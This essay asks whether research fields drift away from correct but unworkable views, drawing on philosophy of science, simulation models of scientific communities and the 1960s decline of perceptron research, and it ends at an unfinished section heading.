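# Do research fields select against correct views that offer no tractable near-term projects?

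## What does it mean for a field to select against a correct view?

A research field is a loose group of people who share problems, methods, journals and funding sources. Its members hold views about how things are or what will work, and they spend their days on projects, meaning work that one person or a small group can finish and show within a grant, a degree or a hiring cycle. A correct view may suggest a dozen experiments for next month, or it may give a researcher nothing to do this year because the instrument does not exist, the mathematics is out of reach, or the money would run out long before an answer came.

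Critics of several fields suspect that views that offer no tractable near-term projects tend to disappear whatever their merits, because journals and funders reward visible output and careers depend on it. The suspicion comes up in the history of chemistry, genetics and artificial intelligence, and in current arguments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. This would be a kind of selection, in which a field's work changes because some people, projects or methods survive and multiply more than others, whether or not anyone changes their mind.

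Put that loosely, the suspicion is hard to test. It runs together what scientists work on and what they believe.

### Acceptance and pursuit

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and Fischer (2026) quotes him on the distinction in *Scientific Promise*. To accept a theory is to treat it "as if it were true". To pursue a theory is to work on it, and scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Nearly everyone in the philosophy of science now accepts some such distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, though many reject the rules Laudan attached to it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, borrow a list of what pursuing a hypothesis involves, which does not include believing it: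 stating it precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them.

Laudan judges whether to accept a theory by how many significant problems it has solved, and whether to pursue it by how many new problems it solves per unit of time. His example is John Dalton's atomic theory. When Dalton proposed it, the theory of elective affinities, on which elements bond more readily with some elements than with others, already had a century of support. Atomism had serious difficulties, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, so chemists could start working on relative atomic weights at once. A chemist of the time could sensibly have worked on atomism while still believing the older theory.

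The discovery of DNA's structure opened a research programme, but a correct result can also close one. David Hilbert's work on the algebraic theory of invariants did this by solving a long-standing problem. Mathematicians who then left invariant theory had finished with it rather than neglected a truth, so any test of whether fields select against correct views has to leave such cases out.

Laudan's speed rule is flawed because a theory's rate of progress depends on how many people work on it. As Fischer notes, a line that stands still because everyone is busy elsewhere may be promising. Suppose a hundred chemists in one tradition solve twenty problems a year, and two chemists in another solve one. By Laudan's rule, a newcomer should join the large tradition because it progresses twenty times as fast, even though the small one solves two and a half times as many problems per chemist. If all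 scientists follow the rule, they can keep a view looking unproductive by not working on it.

### Why solvable problems attract scientists

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), gave the best-known account of why scientists adopt a new theory before the evidence favours it. He used the word "paradigm" for the shared examples, methods and open puzzles that organise a field's ordinary work. A new paradigm has usually solved only a few problems, and those imperfectly, so early adopters must judge it "less on past achievement than on future promise".

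Much of that promise consists of puzzles. According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a paradigm helps a community choose problems that it can assume have solutions. A jigsaw puzzle tests skill because its pieces fit together. Pieces picked at random from two different boxes would not, since even the most ingenious person may fail to assemble them. Kuhn notes that pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles at all. Communities reject problems outside the paradigm as metaphysical, as some other discipline's business, or as "too problematic to be worth the time". They can also neglect data. In the eighteenth century, experimenters measured electrical attraction with pan balances and got results that were neither consistent nor simple. Nobody could use the results to extend the theory, and the field paid them little attention.

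Kuhn thought the narrowing was useful because it made scientists study some part of nature in a depth they would never otherwise reach. He also thought the restrictions relax once a paradigm stops working.

The biologist Peter Medawar offered a similar thought as professional advice. He wrote that "research is surely the art of the soluble" in a review of *The Act of Creation*, according to Today in Science History. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 2008) quotes the fuller passage, which includes the line "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar adds that this is why some of the most important problems in biology are not yet on the agenda of practical research.

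Under Medawar's rule, researchers set aside problems that look insoluble and rank the rest by importance. The problems they set aside can still be important and can be taken up later. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams, replying to Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), drew a stronger conclusion from Medawar's phrase: "For a problem to be scientifically important it has to be soluble." On this view, an insoluble problem is also unimportant. It is easy to move from the first position to the second without noticing. The more serious versions of the suspicion that fields select against correct views require a similar move, from "I cannot work on this" to "this is probably not so".

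### Three claims

There are at least three claims in the suspicion, and they rise in strength.

- The effort claim: fields put less work into views that offer no near-term projects than into equally credible and important views that offer some.
- The belief claim: fields also come to believe such views less, though no new evidence has counted against them.
- The error claim: fields end up with false views as a result, and keep them longer than they otherwise would.

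The effort claim is close to common sense, and it is not by itself a criticism, since researchers have to choose something they can work on now. It could be true even if everyone in the field still thought the neglected view was correct.

The belief claim is more surprising, but it can hold without anyone reasoning badly or even changing their mind. Suppose a field has a hundred researchers, thirty of whom hold a view that gives them nothing to publish. If twenty of the thirty leave for other work and nobody else moves, ten of the remaining eighty hold the view, and support has fallen from 30 to 12.5 per cent. Support can also shift through argument. Kuhn describes how the first supporters of a new paradigm improve and explore it, so that the arguments for it grow in number and strength and more scientists convert. The converts are responding to real arguments, but a view that nobody works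 on gains no new ones, so it looks worse by comparison each year.

The error claim also requires a notion of correctness that is independent of what the field thinks. Kuhn would not have put it this way, since he saw science largely as problem solving and dropped the demand that scientists justify their theories as true. His work therefore describes much of the mechanism behind the error claim but does not support its conclusion.

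### Four cases

A view can be correct or false, and it can come with near-term projects or without them.

| | With near-term projects | Without near-term projects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matter consists of atoms: chemists could determine relative atomic weights. | Gravity has the same strength for all matter everywhere: for a century after Newton's *Principia*, nobody had apparatus to measure the constant. |
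| False | Burning releases a substance called phlogiston: chemists could refine the theory to fit newly found gases. | A stranger can turn lead into gold: the philosopher C. S. Peirce said he would reply that he had no time to make gold. |

The suspicion concerns two of these cells, the correct views that lack projects and the false ones that have many. Scientists can see whether a view offers workable projects (its column), but they need to do the research to learn whether it is correct (its row). Any rule they can follow therefore sorts views by column, and it helps or hurts correct views only to the extent that having projects correlates with being correct. Some people think the two correlate fairly well, since a lack of workable projects may itself be a sign that a view is wrong.

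The gravitational example supports the effort claim but is evidence against the belief claim. Nobody measured the constant for a hundred years, and belief in Newton's theory did not decline, though the theory was leading to a great deal of other work.

A more popular example of a correct view without projects is Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA is the substance of heredity. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), called it premature, meaning that no series of simple logical steps connected its implications to what scientists generally accepted. But historians have disputed how much other scientists overlooked the finding, and those who doubted it had a reason unrelated to projects. DNA has only four bases, which chemists thought probably occurred in equal proportions, so the molecule seemed too monotonous to carry varied hereditary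 instructions.

Whether a view offers projects also changes with time. Alchemists, for example, found plenty of work to do in trying to turn lead into gold. A view is "without projects" only for particular people with particular tools and funding.

False views that offer projects may be less dangerous than they sound because, on reasoning that goes back to Peirce, work on a false view also helps to expose it. In a doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nyrup reconstructs Peirce's "economy" of research, on which scientists should choose hypotheses so as to get the most valuable knowledge for the money, time and energy they spend. Peirce held that an improbable hypothesis can deserve an early trial if testing it takes little of these, because refuting it gets it out of the way. How often work on a false view does expose it is a historical question. Chemists who believed in phlogiston took the burning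 of hydrogen as a strong argument for their theory until they learned what water was made of.

### Why a list of vindicated outsiders settles nothing

Writers on this subject often list scientists whom their fields ignored and who turned out to be right, but nobody compiles a list of the ignored scientists who were wrong. Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Quartz's *Scientific discoveries rejected before proven right* collects twenty vindicated ideas but notes that rejected ideas far more often turn out to be wrong.

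This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only from the cases that came through it. The list leaves out neglected ideas that were wrong, and it also leaves out correct ones that nobody ever recovered. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb argues in Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* that there must have been many of these lost correct ideas for every neglected idea that barely made it.

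A list of recovered views can't show how well a field filters, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a field has neglected a thousand views, twenty of them correct, and has later recovered ten. The filter looks excellent, because it rejected 980 errors and permanently lost only ten correct views. Now suppose that four hundred of the thousand were correct and the field again recovered ten. The list is the same length, but the filter has done very badly, because 390 correct views were lost. Quartz and Loeb may each be right about their half of the missing data, but neither gives a count.

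The usual examples also rarely isolate a lack of projects as the cause. Loeb cites Otto Struve, who in 1952 proposed searching for a Jupiter-like planet close to its star. Struve had a project but lacked permission to pursue it, because his colleagues took four decades to agree that such a risky search deserved telescope time. Loeb also cites Gregor Mendel, whose rules of heredity were ignored for three decades after 1866, although any botanist with a garden and some patience could have repeated his crosses. Alfred Wegener's continental drift is a better example, since geologists accepted it only after they recognised a mechanism, but a missing mechanism is a reason to doubt a theory as well as an obstacle to working on it.

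### Where selection can act

If selection happens, it happens at particular points in a working life.

Selection can first occur when scientists choose a problem. *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009) observes that scientists seldom discuss this choice openly, which can lead them to pick problems whose results will merit publication in valued journals and so bring a job and tenure. A student who reasons this way drops a view that offers no tractable near-term projects before any editor or funder has heard of it, so studies of rejected papers and grants will miss the case.

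Publication comes next. A view without projects yields no results to submit. A project whose results fall outside the narrow expected range fares little better, because in Kuhn's account of ordinary science such results usually count as the scientist's failure. Funders judge plans before there are any results, as with Struve's telescope time. Particle physicists now face this problem on a larger scale. When they ask for colliders costing billions, they must explain why they have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, even though that record cannot settle what a more powerful machine would find.

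Finally, a field can select against a view through how it trains successors. In the natural sciences of Kuhn's day, students learned mainly from textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work, so they saw the problems their teachers had solved but few of those their teachers had dropped. When a new synthesis attracts most of the next generation, the older schools gradually disappear. Benjamin Franklin reported that the Abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrical researcher on the Continent, lived to be the last member of his school, apart from one pupil.

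Small biases at these points compound. If work on an unworkable view gets through each of the four at four-fifths of the rate for other work, it gets through all four at about 41 per cent of the rate for other work (0.8⁴). After a second academic generation, the figure is 17 per cent. Nobody in this example has acted unreasonably or even noticed a trend. Formal models of scientific communities describe this kind of drift precisely.

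### What would count as evidence

The effort claim can be tested by comparing problems that scientists rate as equally important and equally likely to be worth answering, but only some of which are workable now. If the claim is right, scientists should put more effort into the workable ones, and effort should jump when a new instrument arrives, even before it has produced any evidence. It would count against the claim if scientists put effort into problems according to their importance, regardless of difficulty, or if long grants and secure jobs made no difference to which problems they chose.

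Testing the belief claim requires a measure of belief that is separate from effort. Publication counts measure effort, but surveys, private forecasts and correspondence might show what people believe. The claim would be supported if a view lost adherents after its projects ran out, with the evidence unchanged, either because its holders left or because those who stayed grew doubtful. If people who have moved on to other topics still say the old view is probably right, and newcomers agree, the claim fails for that case.

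The error claim requires the most evidence, because its supporters have to show that a false view was in place, that scientists already knew about a correct rival, and that the rival's lack of projects caused the delay in accepting it. Other causes of delay are common. *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, in Physics World, doubts that worse theories delay better ones in the way some people suppose. It points out that nobody clings to a theory they know is wrong, but people are stubborn, and confirmation bias leads them to see what suits them. This doesn't refute the error claim, which doesn't require anyone to knowingly hold a false view, but stubbornness and confirmation bias could explain the same delays. One way to tell the explanations apart is to look at what ended the delay. If a new tool made the correct view workable and scientists adopted it before any decisive result, a lack of projects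 was probably the obstacle. If a decisive result came first, the field may just have been right to wait for evidence.

Evidence against the error claim would include false but productive views that the work they inspired quickly refuted. It would also include signs that the philosopher of biology David Hull was right to hold that scientists mostly chase credit, and that scientific institutions turn this chase into generally reliable results. Either way, the sample has to be drawn from views on record at some date, both right and wrong, before anyone knows how they turned out.

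## How can a field move towards workable ideas without anyone intending it?

Suppose a field divides evenly between two views. The first suggests experiments that people can run now, so its holders each publish 0.8 papers a year, while holders of the second publish 0.2. When a generation retires, universities fill its posts in proportion to the papers each group published, and newcomers keep the view of whoever trained them. The second group wrote a fifth of the papers, so its share of posts falls from 50 to 20 per cent. After another generation it is 5.9 per cent, and after a third, 1.5 per cent.

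Nobody in this example changes their mind or plots against anyone. The second group's odds would fall by a factor of four each generation whether its view was true or false.

The assumptions are strong, though, and relaxing them slows the decline a good deal.

| Second group's share of posts | Start | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts follow papers | 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
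| Half the posts follow papers, half go by lot | 50% | 35% | 23% | 15% |
| All posts follow papers, but the second group spends half its time on the first group's kind of work | 50% | 38% | 28% | 20% |

In the last row, the second group spends all its time on the first group's kind of work. It would then publish as much as anyone, and half the field would go on believing a view that nobody pursued. So the calculation supports the belief claim (that fields come to believe unworkable views less) only where people work on the views they believe.

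Evidence can also slow the decline. Akerlof and Michaillat, in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, model tenure committees that sometimes reject a scientist for holding a false paradigm. They show that the false paradigm may still prevail if such rejections are unlikely and tenured scientists favour candidates who think like them. In the example above, even without favouritism, committees would have to reject three in four holders of a false but productive view just to cancel its lead in papers.

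### Labs that copy the successful

The best-known formal version of this argument concerns methods rather than views. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) wanted to explain why poor statistical practice persists despite decades of criticism. They gathered 44 reviews of social and behavioural science research published between 1960 and 2011, and found that studies had on average a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement over time.

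Smaldino and McElreath argue that a field's methods can change by natural selection, just as giraffes' necks grew longer without any giraffe stretching its neck. Natural selection requires traits to vary, the variation to affect survival or reproduction, and offspring to inherit it. Research habits vary between labs, the habits that lead to publication also lead to jobs, and students pick up habits from their supervisors.

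They simulated 100 labs, none of which ever cheats. Each round goes as follows.

1. Each lab may start a study. Careful labs start fewer, because careful work takes longer. Nine in ten new hypotheses are false.
2. Labs publish their positive results and earn credit for them. They cannot publish negative results on new hypotheses.
3. Ten labs are drawn at random, and the oldest of them closes.
4. Ten more are drawn, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

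The formulas in *The natural selection of bad science* can be used to calculate what a lab gains by carelessness. At the starting level of care, a lab begins a study in 62.5 per cent of rounds and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false hypotheses it tests. At the lowest level, it begins a study every round and wrongly confirms 67 per cent. The careless lab therefore publishes nearly nine times as many new findings, and 88 per cent of them are false, rather than 36 per cent. Over a million rounds, the average level of care fell steadily. Replication didn't stop the decline, even when half of all studies were replications and a lab lost a hundred times the credit of a discovery if its finding failed to replicate, because some careless labs always avoided being caught and ended up with the most credit.

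Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in one part of it. The main conclusion still holds with the error corrected, but labs now briefly replicate almost everything, carelessly, before they return to careless new work.

A view could spread as carelessness does here if holding it changes how fast a lab publishes. Smaldino and McElreath come close to saying this in their discussion, where they warn that people who want to pursue complex questions may find themselves without jobs, but they did not simulate it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies the argument to AI research, with reviewers adapting as well as authors.

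### Why long shots can win

In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) tested whether selection of this kind eliminates risky research and found that its effect is more complicated.

O'Connor also simulated 100 labs, each equally likely to start out conservative or risky. A conservative lab succeeds in 80 per cent of rounds and earns 1 unit of credit each time, so it averages 0.8 units per round. A risky lab succeeds much less often but earns more when it does, from 2 to 20 units depending on the setting. Each risky lab has its own success rate, drawn so that low rates are common and high ones rare. In the setting she used for her main results, about a third of risky labs can never succeed, and the best succeed 18 per cent of the time. Retirement and copying work as they do in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. She ran every combination of settings a thousand times,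 for a thousand rounds each.

Larger rewards helped risky labs, but they could compete with surprisingly small ones. When a risky success earned 10 units, risky and conservative science took over equally often, although the average risky lab earned only 0.5 units a round and the average conservative lab earned 0.8. When a risky success earned nearly 16 units, which made the averages equal, risky science took over every time.

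The average is misleading because only the top labs get copied. At 10 units, the best risky lab averages 1.8 a round, more than twice what any conservative lab can expect, and about three in ten risky labs average more than 0.8. The many risky labs that fail produce no new labs, but neither do most conservative labs, and students of the few very successful risky labs start new ones across the field.

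For the same reason, risky labs did better when O'Connor increased the number of labs drawn each round, since a lab must be further ahead to win an opening when more labs compete for it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that competition for posts makes science more conservative. O'Connor does not claim to have refuted him, because competition may still frighten individual scientists into safe choices while it favours the lineages of those who take risks and succeed.

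Risky science is less likely to win if success is hard to pass on. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can go on to do the same, but a student of Einstein can't count on repeating what Einstein did. O'Connor therefore varied the chance that a new risky lab inherits its parent's success rate instead of drawing a fresh one. With the reward set at 7 units, conservative science tended to dominate when this chance was low, and risky science became more likely to win as the chance increased. Without inheritance, a highly successful risky lab still places its students, but they do no better than others doing risky science, and the lineage dies out.

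That result is narrower than it may sound. O'Connor's even contest at 10 units came from runs with no inheritance of success at all. Poor inheritance raises the reward that risky work needs to spread, but a large enough reward can still make up for it.

### When there is no success to copy

In O'Connor's results, selection can favour long shots, but the same process can't favour correct views that offer no tractable near-term projects.

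Most risky projects fail, but some succeed, and the credit their researchers earn carries the approach into the next generation. A view without projects has no such winners. Its holders are like the third of risky labs whose success rate is zero, so even a prize twenty times larger earns them nothing. Fierce competition hurts them, because a lab with no credit can found a new one only by luck, and luck matters less when competition is fierce.

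If a project takes fifteen years to produce major results, its researcher will have none when applying for a job in year four. A hiring committee that counts results will see no difference between that researcher and one whose view offers no project at all. O'Connor acknowledges that her model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly, and says this pressure might favour dependable work. It probably matters a great deal here, since it can make a risky project unworkable for anyone without a permanent post.

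Better treatment of failed experiments would not help much either, because a researcher who has no experiment to run has no negative result to publish. *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) reviews proposed remedies for the natural selection of bad science, including publishing more negative results and awarding some funds by lottery among labs that keep their false-positive rates low. A lottery could help a researcher with no experiment to run, because winners are drawn at random regardless of output, but only if the researcher could meet the entry condition.

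### Leaving the hard part to others

Wu and colleagues distinguish selection from a second process, in which scientists change what they do in response to incentives. This process can also move a field in a direction that none of its members wants.

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, question the popular belief that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone. They argue that scientists left to themselves explore too little, because each would rather let someone else take the risk and then learn from the result. Suppose, for illustration, that testing a doubtful method takes one scientist a month and has a one in ten chance of success, and that success would save each of ten scientists five months. On average, the test saves the group five months but saves the person who runs it only half a month, so nobody volunteers even though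 the group as a whole would gain.

There is some laboratory evidence that people behave like this. In *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021), participants chose whether to experiment when others could learn from the results. Their behaviour was consistent with free-riding, but some "lonely pioneers" kept experimenting alone.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model a community that can reward discoveries but can't observe how hard scientists worked or how much risk they took. A scientist with no results may have attempted something difficult or may have been idle. Rewarding failure would also reward idleness, so the community rewards results, and scientists choose safe projects to show that they have been working. Very large prizes for major discoveries could draw scientists back to risky work, but Gross and Bergstrom find that such prizes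 would leave scientists worse off overall by making their livelihoods too uncertain, so a community that sets its own rewards won't choose them.

Their model covers projects with an uncertain outcome. Someone who spends five years thinking about a view that yields no experiments is worse off, because they will almost certainly have no results and will look idle the whole time.

### Funding that changes methods without changing minds

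In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses the episode to show how money can bias a field without corrupting anyone.

Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who first proposed the idea, had warned that the drugs might sometimes endanger patients' lives. His group preferred to judge them by whether patients survived, which took years and cost a great deal. Other researchers, among them Joel Morganroth, judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who already preferred this quicker measure. With that money, these researchers published prolifically, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on advisory panels. In time, even researchers without industry money adopted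 the measure. A large trial reported in 1989 showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they caused at least tens of thousands of deaths.

Holman and Bruner also simulated the process, using communities of 20 researchers who share data and update their beliefs rationally. The better treatment succeeds half the time and the worse one 45 per cent of the time, but researchers' methods differ, and some make the worse treatment look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods do this strongly enough. Those researchers then produce more of the evidence that everybody sees, and they train more newcomers, who inherit their methods. The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. A public funder that backed the most productive researchers made matters worse, because company money had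 helped to make them productive. The public funder improved matters if it ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity.

This model comes closest of those here to the error claim, that fields end up with false views because the correct ones offer too little to do. Doctors believed something false, a cautious rival view was on record, and the work it required was slow and expensive. But the companies had a commercial reason to prefer the quick measure, so we can't tell from this history how far cardiology would have drifted towards it for convenience alone. Testing survival was also always possible, and several of the industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger.

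Scientists can also narrow a field by copying each other's ideas, with no funder or hiring committee involved. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists collected data, built theories and borrowed parts of theories from colleagues. The scientists could check a theory only against data the community had already gathered, so they overrated their theories. When they preferred to copy whatever seemed most successful, they weeded out poor theories efficiently but explored fewer alternatives and missed better ones. They also overrated their theories even more, and the problem grew as the world they studied became more complex. Such a community would be unlikely to copy a view that has produced no data to fit.

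### Why ambition can also spread effort

So far, the pursuit of credit has looked like the villain. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the classic case that it can help.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods, and everyone agrees that the first is more promising. Each chemist rationally chooses the first method, and they still have not found the structure. A community that wanted the answer would have put some people on the second method, because extra workers on a crowded method add very little.

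In one version, Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with *n* workers as *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as workers are added. Suppose there are 100 chemists and two methods, with *k* at 0.05 for both and *p* at 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If all the chemists use the first method, the chance of an answer is about 60 per cent. Assigning 57 to the first method and 43 to the second gives the best chance, 83 per cent (assuming, as Kitcher does for simplicity, that the two methods can't both succeed).

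Pure truth-seekers may not reach that division, since each has reason to use the better method. Kitcher considers whether scientists could believe one theory while pursuing another. He argues that a lone truth-seeker should pursue the better-supported theory as well as believe it, and that working on the inferior one makes sense only for a member of a community. Ambition can supply the missing motive. The LessWrong post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* summarises Kitcher's argument that scientists who want recognition will more often pick plausible but neglected hypotheses, where they can be pioneers.

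Suppose that credit goes to whoever finds the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all 100 chemists use the first method, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of the credit, while the first to switch to the second method has a 1.5 per cent chance. Chemists keep switching until 28 have moved. The community then has an 81 per cent chance of an answer, which is almost as good as the best possible, although nobody intended that result.

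But the argument assumes that a lone defector can make progress on the second method. Kitcher also considers methods that progress very slowly until a critical mass of people works on them. If we assume that each method needs 50 workers to reach its full potential, his formula for this case gives the first defector about a 0.04 per cent chance of credit, compared with 0.6 per cent for staying put. At least 26 chemists would have to switch together to do better than they did when everyone used the first method. An even split would raise the community's chance of an answer from 60 to 90 per cent, but no chemist has a reason to switch alone.

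I think this is where Kitcher's optimism runs out for views without near-term projects.

 Ambition sends people towards neglected ideas that one person can advance, and leaves alone the ideas that need 26 people to move at once.

### What these models can establish

O'Connor describes her simulations as mostly "how-possibly" explanations, a term from the philosopher William Dray. Such an explanation shows that something could happen, while a "how-actually" explanation would show that it did happen in a particular field, for the reason given.

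The models work well as how-possibly explanations. They show that a field can drift towards workable ideas even if all its members are honest and never change their minds, so a critic doesn't need to find someone to blame. They also help researchers catch bad reasoning. O'Connor, for example, used one to show that fierce competition doesn't necessarily select for caution.

These models can't show how strong the drift is in any actual field, because the modellers choose the numbers. O'Connor calls her way of assigning success rates "obviously an arbitrary method", though she expects similar methods to give similar results. Smaldino and McElreath did not test their model across the full range of its settings. In her later book *Modelling Scientific Communities* (2023), O'Connor concludes that most such models work best in combination with empirical research.

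Applying the opening example to a real field requires knowing how many fewer results the unworkable view yields, how closely jobs follow results, and how often students keep their teachers' views. Any account of selection in a particular field, such as the researcher John Wentworth's account of AI alignment, depends on all three. If students choose their views afresh, for instance, their own judgement resets the share who hold the unworkable view, however few papers its older holders wrote.

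Career records could also help to distinguish selection from choice, which measurements of scientists' behaviour often fail to separate. If selection is causing the shift, established researchers mostly stay with their topics, and the field changes because of who gets hired and who leaves. If scientists are responding to incentives, the same people move to more workable topics in mid-career. A funder who wants to keep an unworkable view alive would need to pay for new posts if the cause is selection, or make it safe for existing researchers to stay with their topics if the cause is incentives.

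## Why did symbolic AI displace neural networks in the 1960s and 1970s?

In the 1950s researchers had two main ideas about how to build an intelligent machine. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic that people write. Connectionism builds it from neural networks, which are made of simple units whose connections change through learning. Around 1960 both approaches had laboratories, military funding and enthusiastic leaders. By 1970 symbolic AI dominated the field in the United States, and most of the early neural network groups had moved to other work.

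Neural network researchers were right on an important point, that networks with several layers can learn. The testimony about why people left neural network research is also unusually good. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Olazaran (1991) interviewed leading figures from both camps and the officials who had funded some of the work.

### How a perceptron learned

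Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the best-known early network, the perceptron. In the late 1950s, his team built a room-sized machine called the Mark 1 with money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Its "retina" of 400 light sensors fed 512 intermediate units through fixed and largely random wiring. Adjustable connections ran from the intermediate units to eight output units, and small motors set the strength, or weight, of each of these connections.

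An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The learning rule changes the weights only after a wrong answer. It raises the weights on the active inputs if the unit failed to fire when it should have, and lowers them if the unit fired when it shouldn't have.

For example, a unit with two inputs can learn to fire only when both are on. In this example, the threshold is 1.5, both weights start at 0.5, and each correction changes a weight by 0.5. When both inputs are on, the total is 1, so the unit fails to fire and the rule raises both weights to 1. Two active inputs now give 2, which is enough to fire, while one gives only 1, so the unit has learned the task after one correction. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 guarantees that the rule will find working weights in a finite number of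 steps whenever such weights exist.

For some tasks, no choice of weights makes a single threshold unit give the right output. One example is exclusive-or, where the unit must fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so its threshold must be above zero. Each input must be able to fire the unit alone, so each weight must be at least as large as the threshold. But then the two weights add up to at least twice the threshold, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

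An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The direct connections have weights of 1 and the output has a threshold of 0.5, so the output fires when one input is active, for a total of 1, but not when both are, because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

A person can work out those weights by hand, but in the early 1960s nobody had a reliable rule by which a network could learn them. The trainer knows what the output unit should have done and can easily measure its error, but doesn't know what the middle unit should have done. J. K. Hawkins described this problem in a 1961 review, using exclusive-or as his example, and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function if someone knew how to teach the intermediate layers. Rosenblatt suggested in 1962 that errors might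 be passed backwards from the output, which he called "back-propagating", but he had no theory of how well it would work.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians at MIT, published *Perceptrons* in 1969 after several years' work on what such machines could not do. They studied networks with one layer of adjustable weights and assumed that each intermediate unit receives input from only a small part of the retina. Without some such limit, a single intermediate unit could perform the entire computation, and the analysis would be trivial.

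One of Minsky and Papert's test problems was parity, which means determining whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. (Exclusive-or is parity for two points.) They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every point in the image. Each intermediate unit in the Mark 1 could receive at most 40 connections from the machine's 400 sensors, so no amount of training could have enabled the machine to compute the parity of a full image.

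They also studied connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. If each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, the proof resembles the one for exclusive-or. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. The units covering the left end must raise the total above the threshold when that end changes, and so must the units covering the right end. When both ends change, the total is higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. An ordinary computer program can easily solve both problems by working through the image step by step.

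These results concern networks with one adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more layers, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Their judgement turned out to be wrong.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception doesn't need to either. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the final structure, when its supporters saw it as a "temporary handhold". Block was right about what the theorems covered, but he could not offer a way to train the larger networks and admitted that work on them had been difficult.

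### How the early groups ended

Two of the three main American neural network groups had left the field by about 1966, before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. This doesn't fit AI researchers' later account that the book ended neural network research.

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer, led a neural network group at Stanford University. In 1960 he and his student Marcian Hoff devised a learning rule that corrects weights in proportion to the error. They used it in a machine with one layer of 1,000 adjustable weights, and then looked for a rule that would train two layers. A procedure Widrow described in 1962 worked in small experiments but was not guaranteed to work. He told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that if anything made him stop, it was this failure. Meanwhile, the original learning rule was working well in antennas that adjusted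 themselves to filter out interference, and engineers at Bell Laboratories were soon using related methods to clean up signals on telephone lines. Widrow moved into this kind of work and had a distinguished career in it.

The second group, under Charles Rosen at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), started after Rosenblatt visited to recruit people who could build better hardware. It used Army money to build a machine called Minos with 6,600 adjustable weights. The group also failed to train more than one layer, and by the mid-1960s its funding was running out. Rosen recalled that it "was getting harder to do a little more each time". The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. It then spent at least a year and a half persuading the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to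 pay for a mobile robot, which became famous as Shakey.

Rosenblatt never gave up on perceptrons. In his last years he was planning one called Tobermory that would detect a mouse running across the room and report it in speech, and its hardware filled a large laboratory. He also worked on memory in rats and on a way to find planets around other stars. His grants had dwindled by the time he died in a sailing accident in 1971, at age 43.

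These careers show researchers responding to incentives more than they show selection through hiring. Established researchers at Stanford and SRI changed topics in mid-career, rather than being replaced by a younger generation. Selection may have mattered more afterwards, when most new researchers were trained in symbolic AI.

### The money

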